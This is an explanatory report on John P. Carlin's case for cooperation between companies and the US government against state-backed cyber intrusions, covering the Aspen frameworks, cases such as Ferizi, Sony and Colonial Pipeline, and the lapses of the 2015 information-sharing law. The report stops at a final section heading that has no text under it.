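# John P. Carlin on government-industry cooperation in cyber and AI security

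## Carlin's career, the Aspen program and the argument in outline

John P. Carlin (born 1973) is an American lawyer and former national security official who has spent much of his career dealing with attacks by foreign states on American companies. He led the US Justice Department's National Security Division from 2014 to 2016, held senior posts in the department again in 2021 and 2022, and now advises companies at the law firm Paul, Weiss. He was the founding chair of the cybersecurity program at the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that brings officials and executives together to discuss policy. Carlin has long argued that a company should tell the government quickly when a foreign state breaks into its network, and that the government should help the company rather than punish it. His clients have since included OpenAI, so the argument now also bears on the companies that train the most capable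 AI models.

### The argument in three steps

A state-backed intrusion is a break-in to a computer system by a government, or by people working on its behalf. The case for cooperation against such intrusions runs as follows:

1. Private companies see most state-backed intrusions first, because the intruders are in their networks.
2. Only the government can use secret intelligence to work out which state was responsible, and only the government can answer with criminal charges, sanctions or operations to disrupt the attacker.
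3. Each side therefore needs what the other holds. The company has the evidence, and the government has the means to act on it.

The claim that private firms see most intrusions first rests largely on the fact that they own and run most of the systems attackers want to enter. Steinberg (2021), in *Operational Collaboration in Cyber Defense*, a teaching case from Columbia University, adds a legal reason. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence abroad, may not operate inside the United States. If it notices odd traffic entering the country, it may have to notify the FBI, which can then seek a court's permission and consult the company that may be the target. By then the attacker may have finished. These reasons make the claim a reasonable presumption, but they don't include a count of who found intrusions first.

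Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. A company can often describe the malicious files on its machines and the addresses they contacted. Steinberg points out that governments have a fuller view of an adversary's intentions and capabilities, along with the legal authority to go on the offensive. Companies can also disrupt an attacker if a court allows it. Before the 2020 presidential election, a US court authorized Microsoft and its partners to disable the addresses that controlled Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers, while the military's Cyber Command ran a separate operation against the same target. Only the government can bring charges or impose sanctions.

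Government and industry mostly exchange threat information, meaning facts about an attack or attacker that help others detect or stop it, such as the attacker's addresses, malicious files and methods. Companies in the same industry also share it with each other through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). The financial industry's ISAC dates from 1999.

People often confuse a statute and an agency that share the initials CISA. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, called the 2015 sharing law in this report, gives legal protection to companies that voluntarily share threat information. CISA here means the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a part of the Department of Homeland Security that Congress created three years later and that companies can call.

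### A career on both sides of the report

Carlin began as a federal prosecutor in Washington, D.C. He later coordinated the Justice Department's Computer Hacking and Intellectual Property program, a nationwide group of lawyers specially trained in such cases, according to the Aspen Ideas Festival's *John Carlin*. Prosecutors of computer crime depend heavily on the victim because the logs that show what an intruder did usually belong to the attacked company. Without them, there may be little evidence to put before a court.

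He later served as chief of staff to Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, and headed the National Security Division from April 2014 to October 2016. The division's 400 employees handled terrorism, espionage and cyber threats, and there he oversaw the indictment of five members of the Chinese military for economic espionage. He then practiced at the law firm Morrison & Foerster before returning to government in January 2021 as acting deputy attorney general. From April 2021 to September 2022 he was principal associate deputy attorney general, the senior aide to the department's second-ranking official. He joined Paul, Weiss in October 2022.

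The firm's biography, Paul, Weiss' *John P. Carlin*, credits him with a "pivotal role" in shaping the Justice Department's current approach to cybersecurity and corporate crime. According to NACD's *John Carlin*, a profile from an association of corporate directors, he has responded to "just about every major cyber incident", including the North Korean attack on Sony and the Russian SolarWinds intrusion. Both texts are promotional, but they establish that Carlin has been on the receiving end of companies' reports, which few corporate lawyers have. He now works for companies after attacks, and these clients stand to gain if the government is lenient with those that come forward. This does not make the argument wrong, but it means he is not a disinterested witness.

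Carlin set out his view of the threat in *Dawn of the Code War* (2018), written with the journalist Garrett Graff. The book's thesis is that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which cannot match the United States militarily, found a cheap way to steal from it and hurt it through its computer networks. For years American officials kept much of what they knew secret and did little in response. Carlin recommends an approach borrowed from counterterrorism, which involves identifying those responsible, naming them publicly and imposing consequences. All of this is easier when the victim cooperates, which connects the book to the three-step argument.

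### The Aspen program

The Aspen Institute's Cybersecurity and Technology Program, led by Carlin, set up a standing group of experts in 2017. The group has had several names, including the Aspen Cybersecurity Group and now the US Cybersecurity Group. Carlin did not chair it. Its first co-chairs were Lisa Monaco, a former White House homeland security advisor; Will Hurd, a Republican member of Congress; and Ginni Rometty, then head of IBM. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation funded the group.

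The group began with 35 experts, according to the Aspen Institute's launch announcement. They included former NSA directors Keith Alexander and Michael Hayden; the chief executives of Duke Energy and Johnson & Johnson; security chiefs from Facebook and Verizon; Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee; and several academics. Carlin complained in the same announcement that government and business were too often "talking at cross-purposes, even when we share the same goals". At its first meeting, at IBM's headquarters in early 2018, the group chose to focus on cooperation between companies and government, the shortage of skilled workers, and the security of new technologies.

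In November 2018 it published a paper on each. The following year, Carlin announced that 15 companies had committed to the workforce paper's hiring principles, as Brody reported in *15 Companies Vow to Help Address Cybersecurity Skills Shortage*. The paper on cooperation is the most relevant to this report.

Sources differ on Carlin's title in the Aspen program. Lawfare's *John Carlin*, a contributor page, still describes him as the program's chair. He held that post in December 2020, but by October 2023 he was chair emeritus and strategic advisor. The change probably came when he returned to government in January 2021. Aspen Digital's *U.S. Cybersecurity Group*, the current membership page, lists him among the staff and names three other people as chairs, including Christopher Krebs, the first director of CISA.

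### The 2018 framework: who does what

Operational collaboration means companies and agencies acting together against a threat, not just sharing information. The group's paper on it, Aspen Digital's *An Operational Collaboration Framework* (2018), argued that coordination was poor both day to day and in emergencies because nobody had settled which organizations should take part, what each should do, or how they would benefit. The group modeled its framework on the National Preparedness System, which the US government uses to coordinate responses to natural disasters and terrorism.

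Before an attack, in what the group called the steady state, companies and agencies would share three missions: protect, mitigate and prevent. The first two are fairly ordinary security work done jointly. Participants identify the most critical systems, fix weaknesses in them, share threat information, draw up contingency plans and rehearse. Prevention is more aggressive. Participants coordinate the timing of moves against an attacker, such as publicly exposing a campaign, taking down a network of hijacked computers, bringing charges or imposing sanctions, so that the moves reinforce each other. In prevention, the framework limits companies to acting on their own networks but allows government agencies, when appropriate, to mount offensive operations on other people's.

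Once an incident has a broad effect on the economy, national security or public safety, the missions become response and recovery. The participants try to find the underlying cause quickly, share defensive measures that work, and synchronize technical steps such as blocking malicious traffic or rerouting legitimate traffic. Speed is the main difficulty, because the participants cannot choose when to act as they can in a planned takedown.

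The framework goes well beyond what the three-step argument requires. A company could meet that requirement by reporting an intrusion to the FBI and leaving the rest to the government. Under the framework, it would already know its government counterparts, have practiced with them, and have its own role in the response.

The idea began before Carlin took it up. In 2016, eight large banks created a center to work with federal agencies on analyzing threats to the whole financial system, and the Atlantic Council's *How operational collaboration can improve US cyber capability and response* treats that center as the precedent. Greg Rattray of JPMorgan Chase, who did much to develop the concept there, was a member of the Aspen group. He was also a faculty sponsor of Steinberg's case study, so the Columbia and Aspen papers are not independent endorsements of the idea.

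Carlin's documented role in the framework is program chair and spokesman. He told Zurkus (2019), who was writing for IBM's security publication, that the framework "defines the who, and spells out the key actions to make it work". He also called the group's recommendations initial steps and said the problem required a standing commitment. Aspen Digital credits the paper only to "our experts".

### From the framework to a national agenda

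Two years later the Aspen Cybersecurity Group returned to the subject in *A National Cybersecurity Agenda for Resilient Digital Infrastructure* (2020), addressed to the incoming Biden administration and Congress. The authorship is clearer this time. David Forscey wrote the agenda with help from Aspen staff, including Graff, and Carlin appears in it as a member of the group and chair of the program.

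In the chapter on operational collaboration, the Aspen Institute group argued that neither government nor business could act alone with enough scale, scope and speed, which is close to the conclusion of the three-step argument. The group excluded from operational collaboration both "hacking back", where a company breaks into its attacker's machines, and compulsory participation in government programs. Many members came from companies that such a mandate would have covered, which may have made the second exclusion easy to agree on. The group also listed obstacles on both sides. Agencies classified information that companies needed, and companies worried about liability, antitrust law and looking like agents of the US government.

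The agenda differs on one point from the approach Carlin is known for. The group observed that indictments were unusual, since many attackers live overseas, and that attribution is often so slow that attackers can keep doing damage in the meantime. It wanted the FBI and other agencies to reward staff for disrupting attackers' operations and to rely less on prosecutions as the measure of success. Carlin's own formula also allows for disruption, so the difference is one of emphasis, but it is still a good reason not to read the agenda as a statement of his personal views.

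The group's leading recommendation was to create a National Cyber Director in the White House to coordinate work with companies. Congress created the post within weeks. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber strategy, had already proposed it, so it is hard to say how much the Aspen group contributed. People from the group also took government posts. Chris Inglis, a member in 2020, became the first director, and Monaco became deputy attorney general, with Carlin as her principal associate.

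The common framework made less progress. In December 2023 CISA's advisory committee wrote in a draft that the US government still had no policy defining operational collaboration (Friedman, 2023, *CISA advisory committee to propose framework for maturing operational collaboration efforts*). When a new coalition on the subject launched in Washington in June 2026, officials there were still asking for clarity on legal authority, liability and operational rules (Digital Watch, *New Washington initiative targets legal frameworks for collective cyber defence*).

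### The 2023 report on security chiefs

Aspen Digital's *The Evolving Role of the CISO* (2023) concerned the chief information security officer, or CISO, the person inside a company who usually has to deal with an intrusion, whereas the 2018 framework concerned organizations. Carlin's part in the report is unclear. His firm, Paul, Weiss, announced in *John Carlin and Aspen Institute Publish Report on Evolving Role of CISOs* (2023) that he had published it "alongside other members" of the group, but the report names no individual authors. The Aspen Institute (2023) quoted a staff member, Jeff Greene, in its press release.

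The report's central finding is that CISOs are responsible for security across a company, yet often have no final say over security purchases, no part in choosing suppliers and no place in the meetings where executives weigh risks. CISOs, often together with the company's general counsel, typically notify outsiders of serious incidents, but chief executives and boards do not always see those notifications. CISOs also increasingly face personal liability, including possible criminal charges, over whether, how and when their company discloses an incident to the government.

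This complicates the three-step argument, in which "the company" is a single actor that either reports or does not. In practice the decision may fall to someone with limited authority and a personal legal risk. Aspen Digital recommended that companies give CISOs direct access to top executives, control over budgets that affect security, a permanent seat on the corporate disclosure committee and, where possible, coverage under directors' and officers' insurance. The insurance would soften the consequences of a lawsuit or enforcement action against a CISO, but it would not limit the ability of regulators and prosecutors to bring one.

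## How a company's report becomes government action

Carlin described what the government does with a company's report in "Detect, Disrupt, Deter", a 2016 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* published while he ran the National Security Division. Its premise is that no single agency can deal with state-backed intrusions. Wittes (2016), in *John Carlin Uses All the Tools*, quotes the passage where Carlin divides the work among agencies. The Treasury imposes sanctions, the US Trade Representative opens trade proceedings, the State Department applies diplomatic pressure, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies run operations, Homeland Security coordinates information sharing, and the Justice Department prosecutes. Carlin's speeches from the same period explain how evidence from a victim's network leads to one of these responses.

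### From the phone call to the response

The process normally begins when a company notices an intrusion and calls the FBI. In *Assistant Attorney General John P. Carlin Delivers Remarks*, a speech in Rhode Island in October 2015, Carlin urged companies to call early because the evidence "is often fleeting". Computers overwrite their logs, and a company's technicians can destroy traces when they wipe infected machines to get the business running again.

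Investigators then compare their findings with information the government already holds. An internet address or a fragment of code that means nothing to one victim may match evidence from an attack on another. The FBI can also ask foreign police to help find a suspect or stolen data.

If the comparison succeeds, the government can attribute the attack. Carlin said at Harvard in December 2015 that attribution should reach "down to the country, government agency, organization or even individuals involved". How much proof officials need depends on what they plan to do. Criminal charges must be proved in open court, and Carlin acknowledged that some cases involve classified information that prosecutors cannot disclose there. Diplomats and sanctions officials can rely more freely on secret intelligence.

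The government's responses vary. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FBI obtained court orders to take down GameOver Zeus, a network of hijacked computers that criminals had used to cause an estimated $100 million in losses. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that lets the Treasury block the assets of people behind serious cyberattacks. Carlin stressed that the order also covers companies that knowingly receive or use trade secrets that hackers stole. Such companies are more likely than a military hacker in Shanghai to have customers and money in the United States.

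The FBI also warns other possible victims. Carlin said it had given companies more than three dozen classified briefings on threats to particular industries in a single year. He told the Harvard audience that raising an attacker's costs "will always require attribution". But warnings can start within days of a report, because a company can block a malicious file without knowing who wrote it.

### The Ferizi case

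In 2015 an intruder calling himself the "Albanian hacker" left a message for the administrator of an Illinois online retailer's website, demanding two bitcoins, then worth about $500, to "remove all bugs on your shop!" Johnson (2016) notes in *Computer hack helped feed an Islamic State death list* that such demands were typical of the criminal underground. The retailer worked with the FBI anyway.

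The intruder was Ardit Ferizi, a young Kosovar living in Malaysia. According to the Justice Department's *ISIL-Linked Kosovo Hacker Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, he gained control of the server behind the retailer's website on June 13, 2015. The server held personal data on tens of thousands of customers. Ferizi picked out about 1,300 who were US military members or other government employees, and the same day he sent their details to Junaid Hussain, a recruiter for the Islamic State. On August 11 Hussain tweeted a link to a 30-page document. According to the Justice Department's *ISIL-Linked Hacker Arrested in Malaysia on U.S. Charges*, 27 of the pages gave the names, e-mail addresses, e-mail passwords, locations and phone numbers of approximately 1,351 people. The purpose was to encourage Islamic State supporters to attack them.

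Malaysian police detained Ferizi in September. In October, US prosecutors charged him with supporting a terrorist organization, computer hacking and identity theft, which together carried up to 35 years in prison. He pleaded guilty the following June to providing material support to the Islamic State and accessing a protected computer without authorization. The Justice Department's *ISIL-Linked Hacker Pleads Guilty to Providing Material Support* gives the maximum terms as 20 years for the first offense and five for the second. A federal judge in Virginia sentenced him to 20 years in September 2016. He was the first person convicted in the United States of both hacking and terrorism charges, according to Federal Times' *Hacker charged with cyber terrorism gets 20 years* (2016). Carlin publicly thanked the company, which the department did not name.

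The retailer's report could not have stopped Ferizi from passing on the data, because he did so the day he took it. The government would also have known about the threat without the report, because Hussain later published the list for anyone to read.

Without the retailer's report, the government might well have missed where the list came from. Hussain presented it as the result of hacking the US military and government, and the document included the boast "we are in your emails and computer systems". Investigators who believed this would have searched government networks for the breach, when the names had come from the retailer's customer records. The retailer could point them to the right server and to someone who had recently demanded money from its owner.

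The criminal complaint also relied on Twitter screenshots, e-mails and logs, so the FBI might have found Ferizi another way. That would probably have taken longer, and the FBI had little time. An investigator said in a later affidavit, published by the Justice Department, that Ferizi had already left Kosovo on a fraudulently obtained passport and appeared to be fleeing again when police stopped him at Kuala Lumpur's airport.

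The retailer could not have known any of this when it read the ransom note. At an event described in the Atlantic Council's *National Security and the Cyber Threat Landscape*, Carlin said that companies may not realize an incident is more than ordinary crime until it is too late. This is a good argument for reporting small incidents, although we cannot judge from a single case how often they turn out to be large ones.

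### The Chinese officers, Sony and Colonial Pipeline

In May 2014 a grand jury in western Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese military on 31 counts, including economic espionage. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists six victims: Westinghouse, the US subsidiaries of the German solar company SolarWorld, U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies, Alcoa and the United Steelworkers union. Prosecutors alleged that one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while the company was building nuclear plants in China, and that another stole SolarWorld's cost data and its lawyers' correspondence about a trade case against Chinese manufacturers.

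Persuading even six victims to come forward was difficult. David Hickton, the federal prosecutor in Pittsburgh, told Sullivan and Schuknecht (2019), in *Chinese Hacking Steals Billions; U.S. Businesses Turn A Blind Eye*, that companies flooded his office with complaints after he took the job in 2010. At first they all refused to join a public case because they had too much money at stake in China. He eventually persuaded five companies and the union, mostly, he said, because he had grown up in Pittsburgh and gone to school with many of the managers. He could have included hundreds or even thousands more victims. Companies were evidently willing to complain to a prosecutor in private, but a public indictment also needs their agreement to let him present those complaints in court.

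The case also complicates the claim that companies see intrusions first, since the government alerted SolarWorld to its breach. MIT Technology Review's *Cyber-Espionage Nightmare* (2015) recounts that SolarWorld did not know anyone was in its network until the FBI telephoned in 2012 to say that agents had found its stolen e-mails. The steelworkers' union had noticed suspicious e-mails, but its IT director did not suspect the machines that turned out to be infected.

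The attack on Sony Pictures in November 2014 is closer to the process Carlin described. The attackers disabled thousands of computers and stole employees' data and confidential messages. Sony contacted the FBI within hours. In Business Insider's *Here's what Sony's CEO learned from the brutal hack attack last year*, Michael Lynton, the chief executive, recalls that about 20 agents arrived and worked alongside his staff. That gave investigators early access to the malicious software. The Justice Department's *Update in Sony Investigation* lists what they found:

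- Lines of code, encryption methods and techniques for deleting data resembled those in earlier North Korean software.
- The software contained internet addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean ones.
- The tools were similar to those North Korea had used against South Korean banks and media companies in 2013.

Each match required information from both Sony and the government. The FBI alerted other organizations to the software before it publicly blamed North Korea; Frizell (2014) reported the alert in early December. The US imposed sanctions less than two months after the attack.

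Sony's quick report helped, but it cannot fully explain the speed. In a speech to the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Gaming Association, Carlin (2015) said that the casino company Las Vegas Sands had also reported promptly when hackers struck it in February 2014. The intelligence agencies still took a year to implicate Iran publicly. *Sony, FBI weren't on same page during Sony Pictures hack* (Nusca, 2015) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the FBI withheld information from Sony and did not advise it on how to respond. This is compatible with Lynton's account, since agents can help examine a network without sharing their intelligence, but it falls short of the two-way exchange that Carlin promised.

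The benefit to the victim is easiest to measure in the case of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. On May 7, 2021, the company discovered that a criminal group called DarkSide had locked its data and was demanding a ransom. It called the FBI's Atlanta office within hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Pipeline CEO Defends Company's Cyber Info Sharing* (2021). It also paid about 75 bitcoins, worth $4.4 million, against the government's standing advice, as Fortune (2021) reported. The Justice Department wrote in *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* that investigators used bitcoin's public ledger to trace the ransom through several transfers to an address for which the FBI had the private key, which works roughly like a password. On June 7 the department announced that it had seized 63.7 bitcoins, about 85 percent of the ransom in bitcoin but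 only about half of its original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had fallen.

TechTarget's *DOJ creates ransomware task force to combat digital extortion* identifies Carlin as the author of the April 2021 memo that set up the task force behind the seizure. He wrote it as acting deputy attorney general, and by the time of the attack he was Monaco's principal associate.

The recovery was partly due to earlier FBI work. KTVZ's *US recovers millions in cryptocurrency paid to Colonial Pipeline ransomware hackers* notes that the bureau had been investigating DarkSide for more than a year before Colonial called. The case also revealed a weakness in relying on one phone call. Brandon Wales, then the acting head of CISA, told Congress he did not think Colonial would have contacted his agency if the FBI had not brought the agency in. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, insisted that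 it would have. Taking back the ransom may well hurt a criminal business like DarkSide, which wanted money, but a government that spies for strategic reasons is harder to discourage.

### Whether any of this deters states

The five Chinese officers have not stood trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and an arrest was always unlikely. Almost 18 months after the indictment, they were no closer to trial, according to press reports collected by emptywheel, a national security blog. The Justice Department has announced no trial since.

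Carlin's best evidence for deterrence is a pledge that Presidents Xi Jinping and Obama made in September 2015, 16 months after the indictment. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. China had responded to the indictment with denials, so the pledge was a change in its public position. G20 leaders made a similar pledge that November. Carlin also said that the government's most successful tools for deterring other countries had been legal ones, not retaliatory cyberattacks, Federal News Network reported. *Detect, Disrupt, Deter* (2016), an announcement by the Washington think tank CSIS of an event with Carlin, called the indictment "perhaps the most effective cyber-deterrent action ever taken by the U.S."

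Obama had signed the sanctions order five months before Xi's visit, and there were rumors that the United States was about to use it, so nobody can say how much of the pledge to credit to the indictment and how much to the threat of sanctions. It is also doubtful that China kept its promise for long. Sullivan and Schuknecht write that the agreement did not last. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) cites the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams, who pointed to new US charges against Chinese hackers in 2017 and 2018 as a sign that the theft had continued. By 2020 the Justice Department had brought or unsealed 23 further sets of charges against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria, according to *Persistent Enforcement* (2020). That number is hard to interpret because it reflects more active prosecutors as well as undeterred attackers, but one would expect fewer charges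 if the first indictment had frightened many governments.

Two later Chinese campaigns are more serious evidence. Volt Typhoon, which Microsoft and US agencies exposed in 2023, entered the networks of American utilities, transport operators and communications companies. US agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. Salt Typhoon, which became public in 2024, broke into American telephone companies and collected call records and some private communications. Neither campaign mainly aimed to steal trade secrets for Chinese firms, so neither clearly breaks the 2015 pledge. But after ten years of indictments and sanctions, the Chinese state was still willing to break into American companies to spy and to prepare for sabotage. Companies can also report only the intrusions they detect, and the Volt Typhoon hackers had kept their access to some networks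 for at least five years.

Carlin anticipated part of this criticism. At Harvard, where Goldsmith introduced him, he gave three reasons for the government to investigate people it might never arrest. Naming hackers can deter them, since they risk arrest when they travel and lose the anonymity that makes them valuable to clients. Charges show victims that the government takes their losses seriously. The investigation also makes it possible to use other tools, such as sanctions and diplomacy. He has also called indictments "necessary but not sufficient", a more modest claim than the one his critics usually attack.

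The first of these reasons is plausible for hackers who sell their services, but weaker for military officers, whose employer already knows who they are and can keep them at home. The second does not depend on deterrence. Supporters quoted in WNYC's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?* add that detailed charges help Western companies decide whether to do business with Chinese partners, which could eventually reduce investment in China.

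Carlin's third reason seems the strongest, but it supports investigations more than indictments. The United States imposed sanctions on North Korea over the Sony hack without first charging anyone. It needed enough evidence to name the country responsible, and Sony's early report had helped provide that.

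## Why companies hold back, and what the law protects

Carlin thinks the government gives companies a reason to stay quiet. In September 2025 he told a conference held by The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that the government must treat an American company as a victim when a foreign state attacks it. Too often, he said, some agencies help the company while "others are looking to punish the victim". He thought the threat was too serious for the government to lose information as a result.

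At the same event, Timothy Haugh, a retired general who had run the NSA, asked that companies sharing information about a state attack get some assurance that regulators would not use it against them. His request would restrict what regulators can do with a report, but Carlin's principle is a much bigger concession because it could also restrict what they can do about the breach.

Carlin's emphasis was different five months earlier, at the RSA security conference. Paul, Weiss' *Inside Cybersecurity Features John Carlin Panel on Opportunities for Government* (2025) lists the improvements he asked for: closer scrutiny of cyber products from foreign states, more tactical information for companies under attack, and better deterrence. If Carlin is right that companies already want to keep state hackers out but "don't know the right steps to take", punishing them will do little good.

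### What a company's lawyer weighs

Regulators are the most obvious worry. A listed company answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and most consumer businesses answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. The FBI wants to know how the intruder got in and how long the intrusion lasted, and a regulator wants the same facts when deciding whether the company was careless.

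Shareholders and customers may also sue. If the share price falls, investors can claim that executives overstated the company's security. Their lawyers will demand documents, and the company may fear that a technical analysis it gave the FBI will be easier to obtain than one it shared only with its own counsel.

Companies can lose customers when a cyber incident becomes public or, as Hickton found in Pittsburgh, business in China. But since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety, which gives companies one reason to call the FBI early.

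Antitrust law matters more when a company talks to a competitor than when it talks to the FBI. Two rival banks that share information about an attacker may worry that someone will accuse them of coordinating on other things too.

Some evidence suggests that these fears affect behavior. For IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), inspectors general from the intelligence community and six departments reviewed sharing in 2023 and 2024. The Justice Department told them that some companies expected cooperation with law enforcement to bring "negative business and regulatory consequences", and that some saw legal, competitive and antitrust risks in sharing. This is an account by officials of what companies believe, and it does not include a count of companies that regulators punished after a report. The FTC said in 2015 that it would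 look more favorably on a breached company that had cooperated with law enforcement.

### What the 2015 sharing law covers

Congress passed the 2015 sharing law, usually called CISA 2015, to remove some of these fears. It has two main parts, according to Paul, Weiss' *New Federal Guidance on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2016). One authorizes companies to monitor and defend their own systems, and the other protects them when they voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures".

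An indicator is a technical description of a threat, such as a pattern of probing traffic, a software flaw or a method of defeating a security control. A defensive measure is a technique for detecting or blocking an attack. Before sharing either, a company must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat.

The law firm Wiley summarizes most of the protections in *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion*. The four that bear on the lawyer's worries are:

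- **Lawsuits.** Courts must dismiss a suit against a company for sharing threat information if it followed the law's procedures.
- **Antitrust.** Companies, including competitors, may exchange threat information for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law.
- **Public records.** Journalists and rivals cannot obtain the shared information through a freedom-of-information request. Sharing it with the government also does not waive attorney-client privilege.
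- **Regulatory use.** Agencies may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities or bring an enforcement action over them, although they may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules.

Each protection has limits. The last one covers only "lawful" activities, so it offers little help to a company that may have broken a security rule. The protection against lawsuits depends on how a company shares information with the government. Just Security describes a safe harbor for information that companies send through the Department of Homeland Security. Wiley's summary also mentions law enforcement, but the statute generally ties this protection to the department's own channel. A company that calls the FBI first may therefore get the other protections but not the one against lawsuits.

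The largest gap in the law's protection is liability for the breach itself. Suppose an intruder steals a retailer's customer records and the retailer shares the internet address the intruder used. Customers cannot sue the retailer for sharing the address, but they can still sue it for losing their records. A state attorney general can also investigate after learning of the theft from the notice the retailer must send its customers.

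The law is also rather poorly suited to the report Carlin wants. Investigators in a case like Sony's need logs, copies of infected machines and conversations with staff. Much of that material is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure, and some of it may show that the company ignored a warning.

### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress wrote the law to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explains that companies could still lawfully share threat information after that, but without the law's protections.

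The bill that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived the law on November 12, 2025, but only until January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. The law then lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a spending bill on February 3 that extended it to September 30, 2026. Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that this extension was retroactive to the original expiration date. Companies that had shared information during the gaps therefore gained protection, but they could not have counted on it at the time. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that another stopgap then moved the deadline to December 11.

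The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee. He accuses CISA, the agency, of having pressed social media companies to remove posts about elections and COVID-19, a complaint that has little to do with threat information. The agency's leaders at the time denied the accusation. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul says he would support a long-term renewal if Congress adopted his amendment barring the government from pressuring such companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency and has sponsored two bills to extend the law through fiscal 2035.

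Industry has tried to bypass Paul's committee. On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked the leaders of the armed services committees to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version already contained one but the Senate version did not. The groups argued that AI now lets attackers exploit newly found flaws so quickly that defenders have no time for legal delays. The Trump administration also wants a renewal without conditions.

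Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on November 23 that the law was still due to expire on December 11, and by December 5 there was no sign of a renewal. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, too late to affect this deadline.

### Whether protection increases sharing

The most alarming forecast came from Emily Park, a Democratic staffer on Paul's committee. Before the first lapse, she said the flow of threat information might fall by 80 to 90 percent without the law. CyberScoop's *Here's what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month* put this on the high side of the warnings and added that some of the organizations issuing warnings benefit from the law. Park hedged the number with "roughly, potentially", and it is one person's estimate rather than a finding.

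More people predicted that the decision to share would move from security chiefs to company lawyers. Amy Shuart of the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives, told CyberScoop that a good general counsel would notice the missing antitrust protection and hesitate. She expected most private sharing to stop.

That does not seem to have happened. There appears to be no published measurement of sharing during the lapses, but Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change". His account carries some weight because it weakens his own argument for renewal. *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (Daniel, 2025), published that August, had warned that failure to renew would be a considerable blow to cybersecurity. He still thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged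 newcomers. The lapses were also a weak test, since the longer one lasted only six weeks and his members were already used to sharing.

The years when the law was in force provide better data. CISA runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes indicators between computers at companies and agencies. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the homeland security department's inspector general, gives these figures:

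| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The legal protection was the same throughout, so it cannot explain these swings. Much of the fall in 2022 came from one federal participant that stopped contributing, over unspecified security concerns, FedScoop reported. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private security platform, which supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the one for federal agencies. The number of participants, which fell by about two-thirds from its peak, is probably a better guide to how attractive the service is.

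Quality seems to be part of the problem. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, while participation was still growing. In the later IC OIG review, Commerce Department officials said many indicators lacked the context to show whether they were still relevant. The Treasury's security center had received some information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers were active, and it got the department's indicators through a commercial aggregator instead of the government's own service. Private participants who spoke to DHS OIG called the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 it approached gave feedback, and satisfied users may have been more likely to respond.

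In June 2026, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, used these audits to argue against renewal. It contends that companies hold back because government feeds don't provide timely, useful information, and it calls the legal roadblocks "a myth". On antitrust, it points out that the Justice Department and the FTC have long said properly designed exchanges of technical threat data are lawful.

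The group is persuasive about the feeds, although the figures for Automated Indicator Sharing, a single government service, leave out most of what companies tell each other directly or through an ISAC. It is less persuasive about the law, because the antitrust assurance is only a statement of policy and doesn't stop a private plaintiff from suing. Daniel told CyberScoop that a 2024 Supreme Court decision on the authority of federal agencies could weaken such guidance. Companies may be overestimating the legal risk, but even then a cautious lawyer can delay a report.

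IC OIG found that senior prosecutors who review computer intrusion cases could not recall any in which information shared under the law had served as evidence. The Justice Department does not track the number, so this finding rests on memory. It does not undercut cases like Ferizi's, in which the victim worked directly with the FBI, but it suggests that exchanging indicators and calling investigators are largely separate activities. Renewing the law may well help companies exchange indicators without doing much to help them work with investigators.

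### Privacy and the case for penalties

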